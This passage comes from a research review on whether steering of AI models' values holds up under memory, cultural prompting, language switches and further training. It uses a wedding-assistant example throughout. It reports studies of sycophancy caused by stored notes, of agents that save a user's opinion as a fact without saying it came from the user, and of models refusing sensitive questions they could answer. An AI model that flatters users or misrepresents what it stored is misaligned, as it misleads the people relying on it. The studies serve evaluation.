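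Jain and colleagues also tested unrelated synthetic conversations of the same length. These raised Gemini's rate by 9 points and Llama's by 15. Much of the real conversations' effect on these two models may therefore have had nothing to do with the user. The Llama figures are less reliable, because the researchers had to exclude many contexts that made the model produce gibberish.

The profiles came with an instruction to personalise the reply, and the raw conversations did not. This instruction alone may have made the models more agreeable, which is another possible explanation for the profiles' large effect. A tester could check this by giving the model the same instruction with an empty profile or someone else's profile.

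A second test used political explanations, which are closer to values. Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1 Mini each explained a policy on topics such as immigration, with and without access to a student's conversations, and the students rated how closely the explanations matched their own views. The conversations made no significant difference on average. When a model could infer a student's politics accurately, its explanations moved toward the student's views by about 0.25 to 0.5 points on a four-point scale. A model can't mirror values it hasn't detected, so a test in which the user talks only about caterers may miss this kind of drift.

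Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Hidden Costs of Personalization in Large Language Models*, tested 13 models with a user profile, with retrieved conversations, with both and with neither. Adding this stored information worsened the sycophancy results by an average of 61.7%. This is a relative change, so it can't be compared with the percentage points reported by Jain and colleagues.

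### What the benchmark failure rates mean

PersistBench reports much higher rates. It gave 18 models a question that called for an objective answer, along with an average of ten notes about the user. In the median model, the notes led to sycophantic answers in 97.8% of 200 test cases. GPT-5.2 had the lowest rate, at 59%.

These figures don't estimate how often memory causes problems in ordinary use, because an algorithm searched for combinations of notes and questions that made models fail, and the benchmark kept the most effective ones. Each model also answered each question three times, and one bad answer counted as a failure. With one answer per question, GPT-5.2's failure rate was 36%.

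The controls show that the notes mattered, and that their content mattered more than their presence. In five models tested without notes, the average failure rate was about 30%. Some of those failures may be artefacts, because the judge could still see the notes and may have noticed accidental agreement with them. When Pulipaka and colleagues swapped notes between users in a sample of 50 cases, failure rates fell from 59–100% to 6–42%.

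Strictly filtering the notes to keep only those close in meaning to the question cut the average sycophancy rate from 88% to 14%, but it also raised the failure rate on tasks that needed the notes from 20% to 97%. A wedding assistant with such a filter might stop deferring to the bride's dislike of family pressure, but also forget that her grandmother can't sit for two hours.

*OP-Bench* (Hu, Long and colleagues, 2026) includes a test closer to value steering. It uses profiles of 20 people, built from long simulated dialogues, and 100 questions in which a user makes an exaggerated claim about values and invites agreement. A judge model scored how well the replies resisted taking the user's side, with 100 meaning complete resistance.

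| Model | No memory | Simple retrieval | Mem0 | MemU | MemOS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 83.4 | 43.4 | 51.0 | 47.6 | 44.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 87.8 | 67.0 | 62.3 | 56.2 | 62.6 |
| Qwen3 32B | 94.0 | 60.2 | 58.6 | 49.8 | 56.2 |
| Qwen3 8B | 91.8 | 60.6 | 59.3 | 56.2 | 55.4 |

Every memory system lowered the score, by 21 to 44 points. Hu and colleagues also found that each token of stored memory received, on average, more than twice as much attention as each token of the user's question. This is only a correlation, but if a stored note also draws attention away from the system prompt, it could weaken the instruction about tradition.

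Some of these replies may still have been appropriate, just as it is sometimes appropriate to yield to the bride's objections. *MemSyco-Bench* (2026) tests whether an agent ignores, limits, updates or uses a memory as the situation requires. For example, the wedding assistant should use the note when the bride asks how to talk to her parents, but not when she asks on behalf of a friend. If she has made peace with her family, the assistant should update the note.

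### Agents that write their own notes

PersistBench and OP-Bench supply the memories or extract them from finished dialogues. In *Agents Don't Just Agree, They Remember*, Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) instead let the agent decide what to save. They tested 16 models in two agent programs, Hermes-Agent and OpenClaw. In a five-turn conversation, a simulated user made a questionable claim. The agent then answered three neutral questions in a new session, with access only to the notes it had saved.

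In one case, the user insisted that people should never throw things away and should catalogue everything instead. The agent noted this as the user's preference. When the user later asked for a decluttering guide for a client, the agent told the client to catalogue every item.

A judge model rated whether each later answer sided with the claim, used it in its reasoning, treated it as fact or extended it. A run failed on one of these four criteria if any of its three answers did. The four failure rates averaged 68.1% when the agent had saved the claim and 35.6% when it hadn't. The second figure is an essential control because a model may agree with the claim without having heard it from the user.

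The gap of 32.5 points may overstate the effect of saving, because agents chose what to save and were more likely to save claims they had gone along with. Comparing runs of the same task reduced the gap to 28.4 points. Half the tasks concerned social conflicts, where the reference view was the top comment on an advice forum, which people could reasonably disagree with.

Newer models failed much less often. Under Hermes-Agent, the failure rate fell from 70.8% for GPT-5.5 to 15.2% for GPT-6 Sol. But saved notes still made failures more common. Across the latest models from four developers, the failure rate was 40.8% with a saved claim and 16.8% without one.

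Agents often changed the claim as they wrote it down. In 38.8% of the runs, they recorded it with more authority than the user had given it, for example by turning an opinion into a fact or a standing rule. In 25.0%, they left out that it came from the user. The user's phrasing also affected whether agents saved the claim. Hermes-Agent saved 74% of claims that users presented as notes to remember, but only 23% of those presented as personal opinions. So the bride's remark is probably more likely to reach later sessions if she says "remember that this is my own day" than if she just says "this is my own day".

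Mao and colleagues tried several remedies with one model, MiniMax-M3. These are the results under Hermes-Agent when the later questions stayed on the same subject:

| Remedy after the first conversation | Later failure rate |
|---|---|
| None | 36.3% |
| The user takes the claim back | 33.6% |
| The user asks the agent to correct or delete the note | 30.3% |
| The agent treats every note as unverified | 27.8% |

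Taking the claim back helped much less here than in the experiment by Bensal and colleagues, perhaps because their users accepted the correction before the system wrote its notes. If the bride changes her mind a day later, the assistant may agree with her but still keep the old note.

Prevention worked about as well as editing. A strong instruction not to save such claims reduced the share of runs with a saved claim from 22.8% to 14.2%, and the overall failure rate from 35.3% to 29.3%. Fewer notes can't explain the whole 6-point drop in failures, because even if each avoided note lowered the risk by 32.5 points, the overall rate would have fallen by less than 3 points. The instruction also made the remaining notes less likely to overstate the claim, which may have contributed.

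### Has the instruction weakened, or has the baseline moved?

These memory experiments compare a model with and without stored information, but they don't also steer it toward a target value, so they can't show whether memory weakens steering. Suppose the wedding assistant scores +4 for tradition with the company's instruction and 0 without it. After the application adds the note about family pressure, the score with the instruction falls to +1. The invented figures below show two ways this could happen.

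| | With instruction | Without instruction | Effect of the instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| No stored note | +4 | 0 | 4 |
| Note moves the baseline | +1 | −3 | 4 |
| Note weakens the instruction | +1 | 0 | 1 |

The bride would get the same advice in both cases, but the instruction has lost some of its effect only in the second. To tell the two cases apart, the company needs all four combinations of instruction and note. Most memory benchmarks measure only the change in the unsteered column.

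### What happens to people over days and weeks

Real users may also change as they keep using an assistant. *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2026) randomly assigned people to one of three chatbots for relationship advice. One kept summaries of earlier conversations, another received a profile based on a questionnaire, and the third had no personal information. The analysis covers 992 people who completed a 15- to 20-minute conversation on each of five days.

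People felt closer to the chatbot each day and rated it as more competent and useful. These ratings rose by about 0.15 points per session, at similar rates whether or not the chatbot was personalised. Akbulut and colleagues therefore attribute the changes mainly to repeated exposure. Because people were randomly assigned, the similar rates are good evidence that personalisation wasn't the main cause. The evidence for exposure is weaker, because every group talked to a chatbot. No group only answered the daily surveys, so the ratings may instead have risen because people got used to the questions or because the topic changed each day.

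Personalisation did have some effects. On the first day, people in both personalised groups were less inclined to take the chatbot's advice. The chatbot with memory had nothing stored yet, so its instructions to personalise were probably responsible. As in the study by Jain and colleagues, the instruction that accompanies a memory can have its own effect.

In an exploratory analysis, the number of personal details people shared rose faster with the memory chatbot, although they didn't report that their conversations were more intimate. If this holds in ordinary use, memory could reinforce itself, because people would share more with an assistant that remembers them, giving it more to store.

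The study measured users' attitudes and behaviour, not whether the chatbot's own values changed over the five days, so it provides little evidence on whether steering lasts. The same is true of *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), a three-week experiment. It found that people who used a sycophantic chatbot came to expect that making themselves understood by those closest to them would take more effort, and were less satisfied with their real social interactions.

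*LLMs as Oracles* (2026) shows how easily such trends can mislead. Over three weeks, people who used a sycophantic chatbot increasingly treated it as an oracle for subjective personal questions (r = 0.62, p = 0.03). The trend for a balanced chatbot was not significant (r = 0.40, p = 0.19). But a direct comparison of the trends across all three chatbots in the study found no significant difference (p = 0.99), so these results don't establish that sycophancy caused the increase. A tester who finds significant drift in a steered assistant but not in the unsteered one needs to make the same direct comparison.

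### How long is "long-run"?

| Study | Source of the history | Time covered | What it measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geng and colleagues | Models' own debates, reading and research | One session | The model |
| Bensal and colleagues | Simulated conversations | One short conversation, then a question | The model |
| Pulipaka and colleagues | Notes written for the test | No real time | The model |
| Hu and colleagues | Long simulated dialogues | No real time | The model |
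| Mao and colleagues | A simulated user | Two short sessions | The model |
| Jain and colleagues | 38 students | Two weeks | The model |
| Akbulut and colleagues | 992 people | Five days | The users |
| *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* | Real users | Three weeks | The users |

None of this evidence covers months of real use. The longest real history used to test a model's behaviour covers two weeks, and the researchers collected it with one model and then gave it to others. Simulations can include months of dated conversations, but a model or a researcher has to invent how the person changes.

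Short tests may also miss errors that build up. In the experiment by Mao and colleagues, a claim went through one conversation before the test. Over months, an agent might rewrite the same note many times, as a background process in Hermes-Agent does. If each rewrite had a 10% chance of recording an opinion as a fact, and the error was never corrected, the chance after ten rewrites would be about 65%. Rewrites could also correct such errors, so the real figure might be much lower. To find out, a company would have to keep every version of an agent's notes and repeat the same test questions over several months, with and without the notes.

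## Steering toward other cultures and across languages

When the bride switches to Turkish so that her mother can read along, the company has two problems. The assistant's answers may need to reflect what a Turkish family expects of a wedding, which means steering it toward another culture. The assistant also has to keep expressing respect for tradition in Turkish, as it did in English. A model could do one without the other. It might still stress tradition in Turkish while describing an English church wedding, or it might describe Turkish customs accurately without treating them as important.

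### Naming the country

Cultural prompting, the simplest way to steer a model toward a culture, names the country in a single line of the system prompt. In *The American Ghost in the Machine*, Luther and Brown (2025) tested it on eight models, including GPT-5, Claude Opus 4 and DeepSeek V3.1, with prompts for China, France, India, Iran, Japan and the United States. Each model answered a 24-question survey by the social psychologist Geert Hofstede 50 times for each country. The survey scores countries on six dimensions, such as individualism and acceptance of unequal power. Luther and Brown measured the distance between a model and a country by adding up the gaps on all six dimensions.

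With no country named, five of the eight models were closest to the United States. Naming a country reduced the total distance for seven models. For example, DeepSeek V3.1's total for the six countries fell from 1,037 points to 792. The eighth, Llama 3.1, moved away from the named country in five of six cases.

The results also differed between countries. Across the eight models, the distance fell by 22% for India, 19% for Japan, 17% for China and 13% for the United States, but it rose by 4% for Iran and 14% for France. When told to answer as French people, all eight models gave answers closer to the American survey results than to the French ones. DeepSeek V3.1's answers were 209 points from the French results and 60 from the American ones.

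Naming France in the prompt brought the models almost as close to American values as naming the United States did. Their total distance from the United States fell from 1,028 points to 892 when the prompt named the United States, and to 909 when it named France. A drop in distance therefore doesn't show that a model responded to the country named, so tests of cultural prompting need to include prompts that name a different country.

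Hofstede's formulas also magnify small differences. The score for acceptance of unequal power is

PDI = 35(m₇ − m₂) + 25(m₂₀ − m₂₃) + C

where each m is the average answer to one question on a five-point scale and C is a constant. If the average answer to question 7 rises by half a point, the score rises by 17.5. That is more than the average gap of 15 points that Luther and Brown allow for a strong match. They also found that most of the differences on each dimension came from one or two questions, so a model that reads a single question differently can appear to have changed culture.

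A model can match some countries' values by accident. *An Evaluation of Cultural Value Alignment in LLM* (2025) found that models' answers for all countries were close together, near the middle of almost every dimension, while the countries' actual scores were spread out. Suppose country A scores 50 on some dimension, country B scores 90, and a model answers 52 for both. Its error for country A is only 2 points, but it hasn't adapted to country A at all. The paper therefore considers both the error and how far a model's answers for each country depart from the global average.

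### Searching for a better prompt

A handwritten line such as "You are a citizen of Turkey" may not be the best prompt. *Prompt Programming for Cultural Bias and Alignment of Large Language Models* (Eren, Michalak and colleagues, 2026) uses software to search for better ones. One model proposes instructions, the model under test answers ten survey questions under each, and the software keeps the instruction that brings the answers closest to the countries' real positions on the two World Values Survey axes. The researchers ran the search on 80% of the countries and tested the result on the other 20%, rotating the countries until each had been in the test group.

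| Model | No country named | Handwritten line | Best search method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 2.22 | 0.97 | 1.35 |
| Llama 4 | 2.82 | 2.01 | 0.82 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 3.09 | 2.01 | 1.50 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 2.79 | 1.69 | 1.37 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 3.15 | 1.78 | 1.36 |

The figures are average distances from the real countries. The handwritten line helped every model, and the search improved on it for four of the five. The search needed a capable model to propose the instructions, though. When a model with one billion parameters proposed them, the search clearly improved on the handwritten line only for Llama 4.

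The test used new countries but the same ten questions as the search. An instruction could score well by leading the model to recall published survey results, without changing the advice the model would give someone planning a wedding. Eren and colleagues acknowledge that a shorter distance on the map doesn't guarantee appropriate behaviour in open-ended conversation.

### Steering along the survey axes

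Dang, Kieu and Masud (2026), in *Scenario-based Probing and Steering Cultural Values in Large Language Models*, replaced the survey questions with dilemmas, because models often give neutral answers to direct questions about values. Where the survey asks how important religion is, one dilemma describes a company that may replace religious holidays with elective ones, and the model has to support or oppose the change. The dataset has 600 dilemmas about family, work and law, half for building steering vectors and half for testing. The score is

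P = e^(z₊) / (e^(z₊) + e^(z₋))

where z₊ is the model's raw score for the secular or self-expressive option and z₋ is its raw score for the traditional or survival option. With raw scores of 2 and 1, P is 0.73. The researchers put the options in random order, so a preference for the letter A should mostly average out.

Sixty-five Vietnamese people answered the ten survey questions and 30 matching dilemmas, as a check on whether the dilemmas measure the same values as the survey. On six of the ten topics, their direct answers were significantly linked to their choices in at least one of two statistical tests. The correlation was 0.65 for the importance of God and 0.58 for respect for authority. For trust it was −0.30, which suggests that people's choices tended to contradict their direct answers. National pride and happiness showed no significant link. The dilemmas therefore look like a fair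 measure of religion and authority, which matter most for the wedding, but a weaker measure of a whole culture. The check covered only one of the four target countries.

Dang and colleagues steered three small models toward Denmark, India, Mexico and Vietnam. The steering vectors came from the opposing options in the dilemmas and contained nothing about any country. The most detailed prompt described a person from the country, with answers based on the national averages. Each cell in the table shows the distance from the real country with no steering, then with this prompt, then with both the prompt and the vectors.

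| Target | Qwen3 4B | Llama 3.2 3B | Gemma 3 4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Denmark | 2.08 → 2.03 → 0.48 | 1.71 → 1.68 → 1.30 | 2.14 → 1.19 → 1.63 |
| India | 3.59 → 2.40 → 0.63 | 2.45 → 2.20 → 1.86 | 3.66 → 2.55 → 0.75 |
| Mexico | 3.81 → 3.48 → 0.59 | 2.65 → 2.76 → 2.05 | 3.90 → 3.02 → 1.60 |
| Vietnam | 2.97 → 2.87 → 0.30 | 1.80 → 1.53 → 1.14 | 3.05 → 1.18 → 1.67 |

Combining the profile with the vectors worked very well for Qwen and moderately well for Llama, which the profile alone didn't significantly improve. For Gemma, adding the vectors made the match with Denmark and Vietnam worse. Gemma's accuracy on a general knowledge test also fell from 61% to 53% under one version of the combined method, while Qwen's fell from 73% to 70%.

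The comparison probably underrates prompting. The researchers tuned the strength of the vectors separately for each country, to bring the model as close to that country as possible, but didn't tune the profiles. The profiles may also contain a mistake. The Danish profile describes its subject as "Not very happy" and the Mexican one as "Not at all happy", although surveys regularly rank Denmark among the happiest countries. Unhappiness counts toward survival values on this map, so the Danish profile may have pushed the models away from Denmark.

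### Moving one axis moves the other

The vectors were also imprecise. To measure this, Dang and colleagues define an entanglement ratio:

E = |unintended change| / |intended change|

If a vector moves a model 0.50 units toward traditional values, as intended, and 0.40 units toward survival values, E is 0.8. If the two axes moved independently, E would be 0. With vectors alone, the average E was 0.72 for Llama, 0.77 for Gemma and 0.81 for Qwen. A company that used such a vector to make its assistant respect tradition might also make it focus more on money. When the bride asks about vows, for example, the assistant might discuss the cost of the hall.

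Some entanglement is to be expected, because the axes are also correlated across countries, at 0.474. If both axes had the same spread, a country one unit more traditional than another would be, on average, about 0.47 units closer to the survival end. Vectors that reproduced only this pattern would have an E of about 0.47, so the axes seem more tightly linked in these models than in real countries. This comparison is rough, partly because E ignores the direction of the unintended change, so random side effects also raise it.

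In principle, a second vector could cancel the side effect. Suppose the tradition vector moves a model 1 unit toward tradition and 0.8 toward survival, and the survival vector does the reverse. To move 1 unit toward tradition and none toward survival, the system would have to add 2.78 times the tradition vector and subtract 2.22 times the survival vector:

2.78 × 1 − 2.22 × 0.8 ≈ 1
2.78 × 0.8 − 2.22 × 1 ≈ 0

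Steering a model toward the values of a society that combines strong religious tradition with high self-expression would be hard and may be impossible, because the effect of the vectors levelled off as their strength increased, and the text became less fluent.

Combining the vectors with the profile reduced E to 0.53 for Llama, but only to 0.73 for Gemma and 0.74 for Qwen. Llama's ratio under the combined method also varied by subject, from 0.36 for legal dilemmas to 0.47 for family dilemmas and 0.83 for dilemmas at work. A company should measure these side effects in the kind of conversation its assistant will have.

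### Answers that safety training suppresses

A model may know how people in a country would answer and still refuse to say so. Zahraei, Tur and colleagues (2026), in *How Safety Training Suppresses Cultural Knowledge in LLMs*, put 864 survey questions about 16 countries in the Middle East and North Africa to 26 models. They classed 29 of the questions as sensitive, because they concern topics that safety training often targets, such as gender equality and religious tolerance. The accuracy of an answer is

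A = 1 − |ŷ − y| / (y_max − y_min)

where ŷ is the model's answer, y is the country's average answer, and y_max and y_min are the ends of the scale. On a scale from 1 to 4, a model that answers 2 when the average is 3.5 scores 0.5.

When a model refused to answer, Zahraei and colleagues looked at the probabilities it gave to the valid answers at that moment. On sensitive questions, the answers these probabilities favored had an average accuracy of 0.718, compared with 0.690 for the answers that models actually gave, and they were more accurate in 19 of 23 models. The researchers call this the alignment veto. In one version of OLMo 3, refusals of sensitive questions rose from 9% to 19% to 36% over three stages of training, while the accuracy of the answers it did give did not fall.

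The difference between 0.718 and 0.690 is small, and the refused questions may have been easier than the answered ones. The gap in average accuracy also disappeared when the researchers widened the sensitive group to 222 questions. Experiments that intervened during generation are more convincing, because when an intervention stopped a model from refusing, the model gave the answer its probabilities had already favoured.

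Refusal was the main problem for 11 of the 29 sensitive questions. On 9 others, mostly about gender equality, the models answered readily but inaccurately, and on the remaining 9 they did fairly well. Asking how an average person from the country would respond, instead of telling the model to be that person, brought out some of the suppressed answers, but rewording can't produce an answer that the model doesn't have.

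An assistant might refuse to say whether a wife should promise to obey her husband, though few other questions about a wedding will trigger a refusal. Testers should count refusals separately from advice that favours the wrong value, because the two failures need different remedies.

### Carrying a steering vector into another language

The second problem is whether the company's steering toward a value still works when the language changes. In *Dual Mechanisms of Value Expression*, Han, Lim and colleagues (2026) built vectors for the ten Schwartz values from English text and tested them in four other languages. They made two vectors for each value, one from replies to ordinary requests and one from replies to the same requests with a system prompt that named the value.

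They then applied the vectors to Qwen2.5 7B while it answered translated versions of the Portrait Values Questionnaire, either by choosing a rating or by writing free text that a judge model scored. The table shows the average increase in the score for the target value.

| Format | Source of the vector | English | Chinese | Spanish | French | Korean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rating, 6-point scale | Ordinary replies | 1.86 | 1.37 | 2.13 | 2.05 | 1.29 |
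| Rating, 6-point scale | Prompted replies | 2.44 | 1.49 | 2.71 | 2.46 | 1.95 |
| Free text, 0 to 10 | Ordinary replies | 1.03 | 0.85 | 1.01 | 1.06 | 0.93 |
| Free text, 0 to 10 | Prompted replies | 1.12 | 0.80 | 1.23 | 1.27 | 0.78 |

The English vectors worked in every language. They did about as well as in English, or better, in Spanish and French, but usually lost between 10% and 40% of their effect in Chinese and Korean. These are averages over ten values, so they could hide a failure for a single value such as tradition.

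Part of the effect may come from vocabulary. The researchers removed from each prompted vector everything it shared with the matching ordinary one. Averaged over the five languages, the remainder still raised the ratings by 1.62 points, compared with 2.21 for the full prompted vector, but its effect in free text was only half as large, 0.52 compared with 1.04. The remainder mainly promoted words closely tied to the value, such as "achieve" and "excellence" for achievement, including their equivalents in other languages. It also made the model more likely to follow instructions unrelated to values. A vector could therefore raise the ratings on a Turkish questionnaire by making the model respond to the Turkish word for tradition.

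In *Same Values, Different Languages?*, Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026) wrote 14,400 dilemmas in Chinese about 12 Chinese social values, such as harmony, patriotism and integrity, and translated them into English, Japanese, Russian, Arabic and Spanish. Steering vectors from the Chinese version raised support for the values in all five translated languages.

Without steering, the same model could give different answers in different languages. Mistral 7B's average support for the values was 64 points in Chinese and 91 in Russian. Steering added 20 points in Chinese but only 2 in Russian, where there was little room for improvement. Qwen3 8B's gains in four languages were more even, ranging from 3 to 7 points.

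Most of the models already supported these values strongly, and the rejected options put short-term or personal gain first. The steering therefore mostly strengthened an existing preference. Steering toward tradition and away from independence would be a harder test, because both values are acceptable and the model may favour independence in every language.

### Prompting in the local language

*DeepSeek's WEIRD Behavior* (Luther and Brown, 2025) tested whether models adapt to a culture when someone writes in its language. Six models took the Hofstede survey in English and in Chinese, with and without a line that named a country. The table shows the models' total distance from the real survey results for China.

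| Language of the prompt | No country named | China named |
|---|---|---|
| English | 1,350 | 948 |
| Chinese | 1,145 | 1,059 |

Switching to Chinese without naming a country brought the models 15% closer to China. Naming China in an English prompt brought them 30% closer. Doing both gave a worse result than naming China in English.

The study also included prompts that named the United States. For the two countries together, naming the country reduced the total distance by 18.7% in English and 4.9% in Chinese. The English reduction came entirely from China. Naming the United States in English slightly increased the distance, from 655 points to 682, probably because the models were already close. The percentages exaggerate the contrast between the languages because the Chinese prompts started closer to China and had less room to improve, though the English prompt still ended up closest.

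When Zahraei and colleagues switched from English to Arabic, Persian or Turkish, accuracy fell by 0.05 on average. It fell for nearly all the models, including those that specialise in Arabic, and it fell more in Persian and Turkish than in Arabic.

The models also distinguished less between countries when prompted in Arabic. The researchers named 14 Arabic-speaking countries in turn, and the models gave the same answer for all of them on 66.5% of the questions in Arabic, compared with 46.5% in English. The answers for Iraq and Sudan, for example, were almost identical. Inside three of the models, the features most specific to a language were much more selective than those most specific to a country, so the Arabic script may have influenced the answers more than the country's name did.

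These results could mean that the models understand these cultures less well in the local language, or that they are worse at Arabic, Persian and Turkish in general. Zahraei and colleagues say that their experiment can't separate the two explanations.

### Why a vector can transfer when a language cue fails

A steering vector only has to strengthen one value, and the model doesn't have to interpret it. For a prompt in the local language to work, the model has to infer from the language which culture is relevant, recall what people there value, and change its answer to match. The prompt can fail even if the model represents tradition in much the same way in English and Turkish.

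Han, Agrawal and Briakou (2025), in *Rethinking Cross-Lingual Alignment*, found signs that these tasks depend on different parts of a model. They distinguished universal questions, which have the same answer everywhere, such as how much of the body is water, from local questions, whose answer should depend on the language, such as the emergency number. They tried four methods that bring a model's internal representations of different languages closer together. On average over six languages, all four improved answers to universal questions, by up to 2.3 percentage points, and worsened answers to local questions, by up to 3.4 points.

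In a 48-layer model, steering toward English helped most with universal questions at layer 20, while steering toward local answers worked best at layer 28. Han, Lim and colleagues found that their value vectors also worked best in the middle layers. One explanation for both results is that the middle layers hold meanings that many languages share, including the meaning of tradition, while later layers do more to choose an answer that fits the place. This would also explain how a model can get better at sharing knowledge between languages but worse at using the language as a clue to the culture. But the layer experiment tested factual knowledge, so this explanation still needs to be tested directly on values.

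Vector tests measure success by how much a score rises, while prompt tests measure it by how close the answers come to a target. Suppose an unsteered assistant scores 0 for tradition in English and −2 in Turkish, and a vector adds 4 points in both. The steering transferred perfectly, but the steered scores are +4 in English and +2 in Turkish. If the family needs advice at +4, only the English version provides it. The company should compare each language with its own unsteered baseline to see whether the steering transferred, and compare the final scores to see whether the bride and her mother would get similar advice.

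The scores also have to mean the same thing in both languages. A judge model may rate Turkish advice differently from its English translation, so the company should have bilingual people rate a sample of both.

All of these experiments tested each language with separate questions, but the bride switches to Turkish after fifty turns in English. Those turns, which include the assistant's earlier advice, remain in the context and might lead the assistant to keep expressing the target value in Turkish, or to keep following English-speaking customs. A tester could check by copying the conversation at turn fifty, asking the next question in English in one copy and in Turkish in the other, and doing the same with the unsteered assistant. In a third copy, the tester could continue in English but change the family's background, to separate the effect of culture from that of language.

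### Answers that depend on the format

Nearly all the evidence about culture comes from surveys. In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) argue that such results are unstable. They asked five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 180 opinion questions with four answer options each. Then they reversed the order of the options, or asked for the text of an answer instead of its number, neither of which changes the meaning of the question.

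These changes often shifted the answers, on a scale from 0 to 1, by more than the standard deviation between countries in the human data (0.114). One step on a four-option question is 0.33, so the average would move this far if about a third of the answers moved one step in the same direction. Khan and colleagues also found that a model's match with a culture on a few dimensions poorly predicted its match on others, and that even optimised prompts produced erratic answers unlike those of any human population.

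This last finding can be true alongside the success of the prompt search by Eren and colleagues, although the two seem to conflict. Their map reduces ten answers to two coordinates, so many different sets of answers lead to the same point. If a coordinate were just the average of two answers, about religion and national pride, a model that answered 9 and 3 would have the same coordinate as a country that answered 6 and 6. A model can therefore closely match a country on the map while giving a combination of answers that nobody there would give.

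The objection most weakens claims about a model's absolute position, such as the claim that most models are closest to the United States. Comparing steered and unsteered answers in the same format is safer, because a shift that affects both equally cancels out. As precautions, Dang and colleagues also put the options in random order, and Eren and colleagues averaged over several descriptions of the respondent.

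Even with these precautions, a format might also change how strongly a model responds to steering. A tester should repeat the whole comparison in a second format and trust only effects that clearly exceed the difference between the two. By this standard, Qwen's shift of 2.67 units toward Vietnam is more likely to be real than Llama's shift of 0.66.

### Why national averages make poor targets

Even a stable survey score might measure closeness to the wrong target, such as a country's average answer. Suppose half the people in a country rate the importance of religion at 2 out of 10 and the other half at 10. A model that always answers 6 would match the average exactly, although nobody in the country gave that answer.

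This happens to some extent in practice. When Zahraei and colleagues asked models how an average person from a country would respond, the models' answers moved closer to the country's average but became less varied. As a result, the distribution of answers matched the human distribution slightly less well than before. The Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures how much two distributions differ, rose from 0.435 to 0.451.

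The national profiles that Dang and colleagues wrote have a similar weakness. For each question, they took the answer nearest to the country's average, and they combined these answers to describe one person. Few real people may hold that combination of views. The researchers acknowledge that national averages overlook subcultures and differences between individuals.

A country's average values are more useful for simulating a survey than for advising a person. In Turkey, as elsewhere, a devout family and a secular one may want very different weddings. Naming the country in the prompt gives the assistant a rough first guess, but a sentence about what the grandparents expect would be much more informative. The assistant may also treat the guess as fact and recommend a custom that the family has never followed.

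The 65 Vietnamese respondents each answered both the survey questions and the dilemmas, which makes a better test possible. A tester could give a model one person's survey answers and check whether it predicts that person's choices in the dilemmas better than the national profile does. If it doesn't, the model may be relying on a stereotype of the country and ignoring the person's answers.

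## Further training and changes of deployment

The company might later fine-tune the assistant on customer-service transcripts, which, unlike switching to Turkish, would change its weights, or the developer might replace it. Further training could remove a respect for tradition that earlier training had instilled. The company might also give the assistant a new job, such as writing wedding speeches, without changing its weights.

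### Which stage of training sets the values

Between pretraining and post-training, developers sometimes add midtraining, which continues pretraining on a smaller set of chosen documents. Post-training usually starts with supervised fine-tuning on example requests with good replies, followed by preference optimisation on pairs of replies, where one reply in each pair is marked as better. After release, the developer or a customer can train the model again with any of these methods.

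Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Value Drifts*, tracked how values changed during post-training. They saved copies of Llama 3 and Qwen3 models during training and gave each copy 550 questions on 11 topics, such as immigration. GPT-4o estimated the probability that each answer was supportive, neutral or opposed. If v(s) is the average probability of stance s, two numbers describe how it changes over a stage:

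Drift magnitude = v(s) at the end − v(s) at the start

Drift time = steps until v(s) nears its highest or lowest point / all steps in the stage

When the researchers fine-tuned Llama 3 3B on WildChat, a collection of real conversations with GPT-3.5, its answers on immigration had a drift magnitude of 0.38 and a drift time of 0.09. A model would get the same two values if, for example, its probability of a neutral answer rose from 0.30 to 0.68 over 10,000 steps and was already near its peak by step 900.

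Fine-tuning the same model on Alpaca, a set of synthetic tasks, raised neutral answers by only 0.01 and supportive ones by 0.15. This difference matched the training data, as 72% of the relevant WildChat examples were neutral, while 67% of the Alpaca examples were supportive. Neither dataset was designed to teach values, so fine-tuning the wedding assistant on customer-service transcripts could also change its values by accident.

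Preference optimisation usually changed the models' stances less, and Bhatia and colleagues call the drift minimal. On climate change, however, two methods, SimPO and PPO, raised support by 0.27 and 0.20 respectively, both more than the 0.15 that Alpaca produced on immigration.

They attribute the generally small changes to standard datasets, in which the better and worse replies differ mostly in style. To test this, they created pairs of replies, one supporting a position and the other opposing it. When the supportive reply was marked as better, direct preference optimisation raised support for immigration by 0.53 and SimPO by 0.15. PPO had no effect, probably because it penalises moving away from the starting model. When the opposing reply was marked as better, direct preference optimisation moved the model only partway towards opposing immigration, since the model had rarely done so before.

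Preference optimisation can therefore change a model's values if the two responses in each training pair clearly differ in the values they express. Pairs made to teach respect for tradition would meet this condition, but so would pairs that a later developer made to teach independence.

There is some evidence that fine-tuning matters as much in large models. Google DeepMind fine-tuned the pretrained versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash and compared them with the production models, which had also gone through reinforcement learning. The two sets scored similarly on several safety tests. However, these tests covered behaviour such as cheating and unsafe replies, not values such as tradition, and the researchers don't claim that the result holds for other model families.

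### Values from the start of pretraining

If fine-tuning sets values this quickly, further fine-tuning should be able to reset them. In *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026) tested whether values last longer when a model learns them from the beginning. They added short first-person reflections, based on a written set of principles, to about 10% of the pretraining documents. They trained three-billion-parameter models with the reflections throughout pretraining, only during midtraining, or not at all, and then gave all the models the same fine-tuning.

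In moral dilemmas, the models that saw the reflections early ranked truthfulness and justice highest. The models that saw them only in midtraining, and those that never saw them, ranked learning and creativity highest.

The researchers then trained every model on 60,000 samples of chemistry teaching material. Afterwards, all the models followed the principles less well and made riskier choices in the dilemmas, but those with early reflections still did best. This doesn't show that early values fade more slowly, because a model that falls from 80 to 60 still scores higher than one that falls from 60 to 40, even though both lose 20 points. The chemistry training also left the models unable to answer with a single letter, so the researchers changed the answer format, which makes scores from before and after the training less comparable.

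Early reflections did not clearly protect against harmful requests. On one set of such requests, the success rate rose from about 2% to between 20% and 60%, depending on the model.

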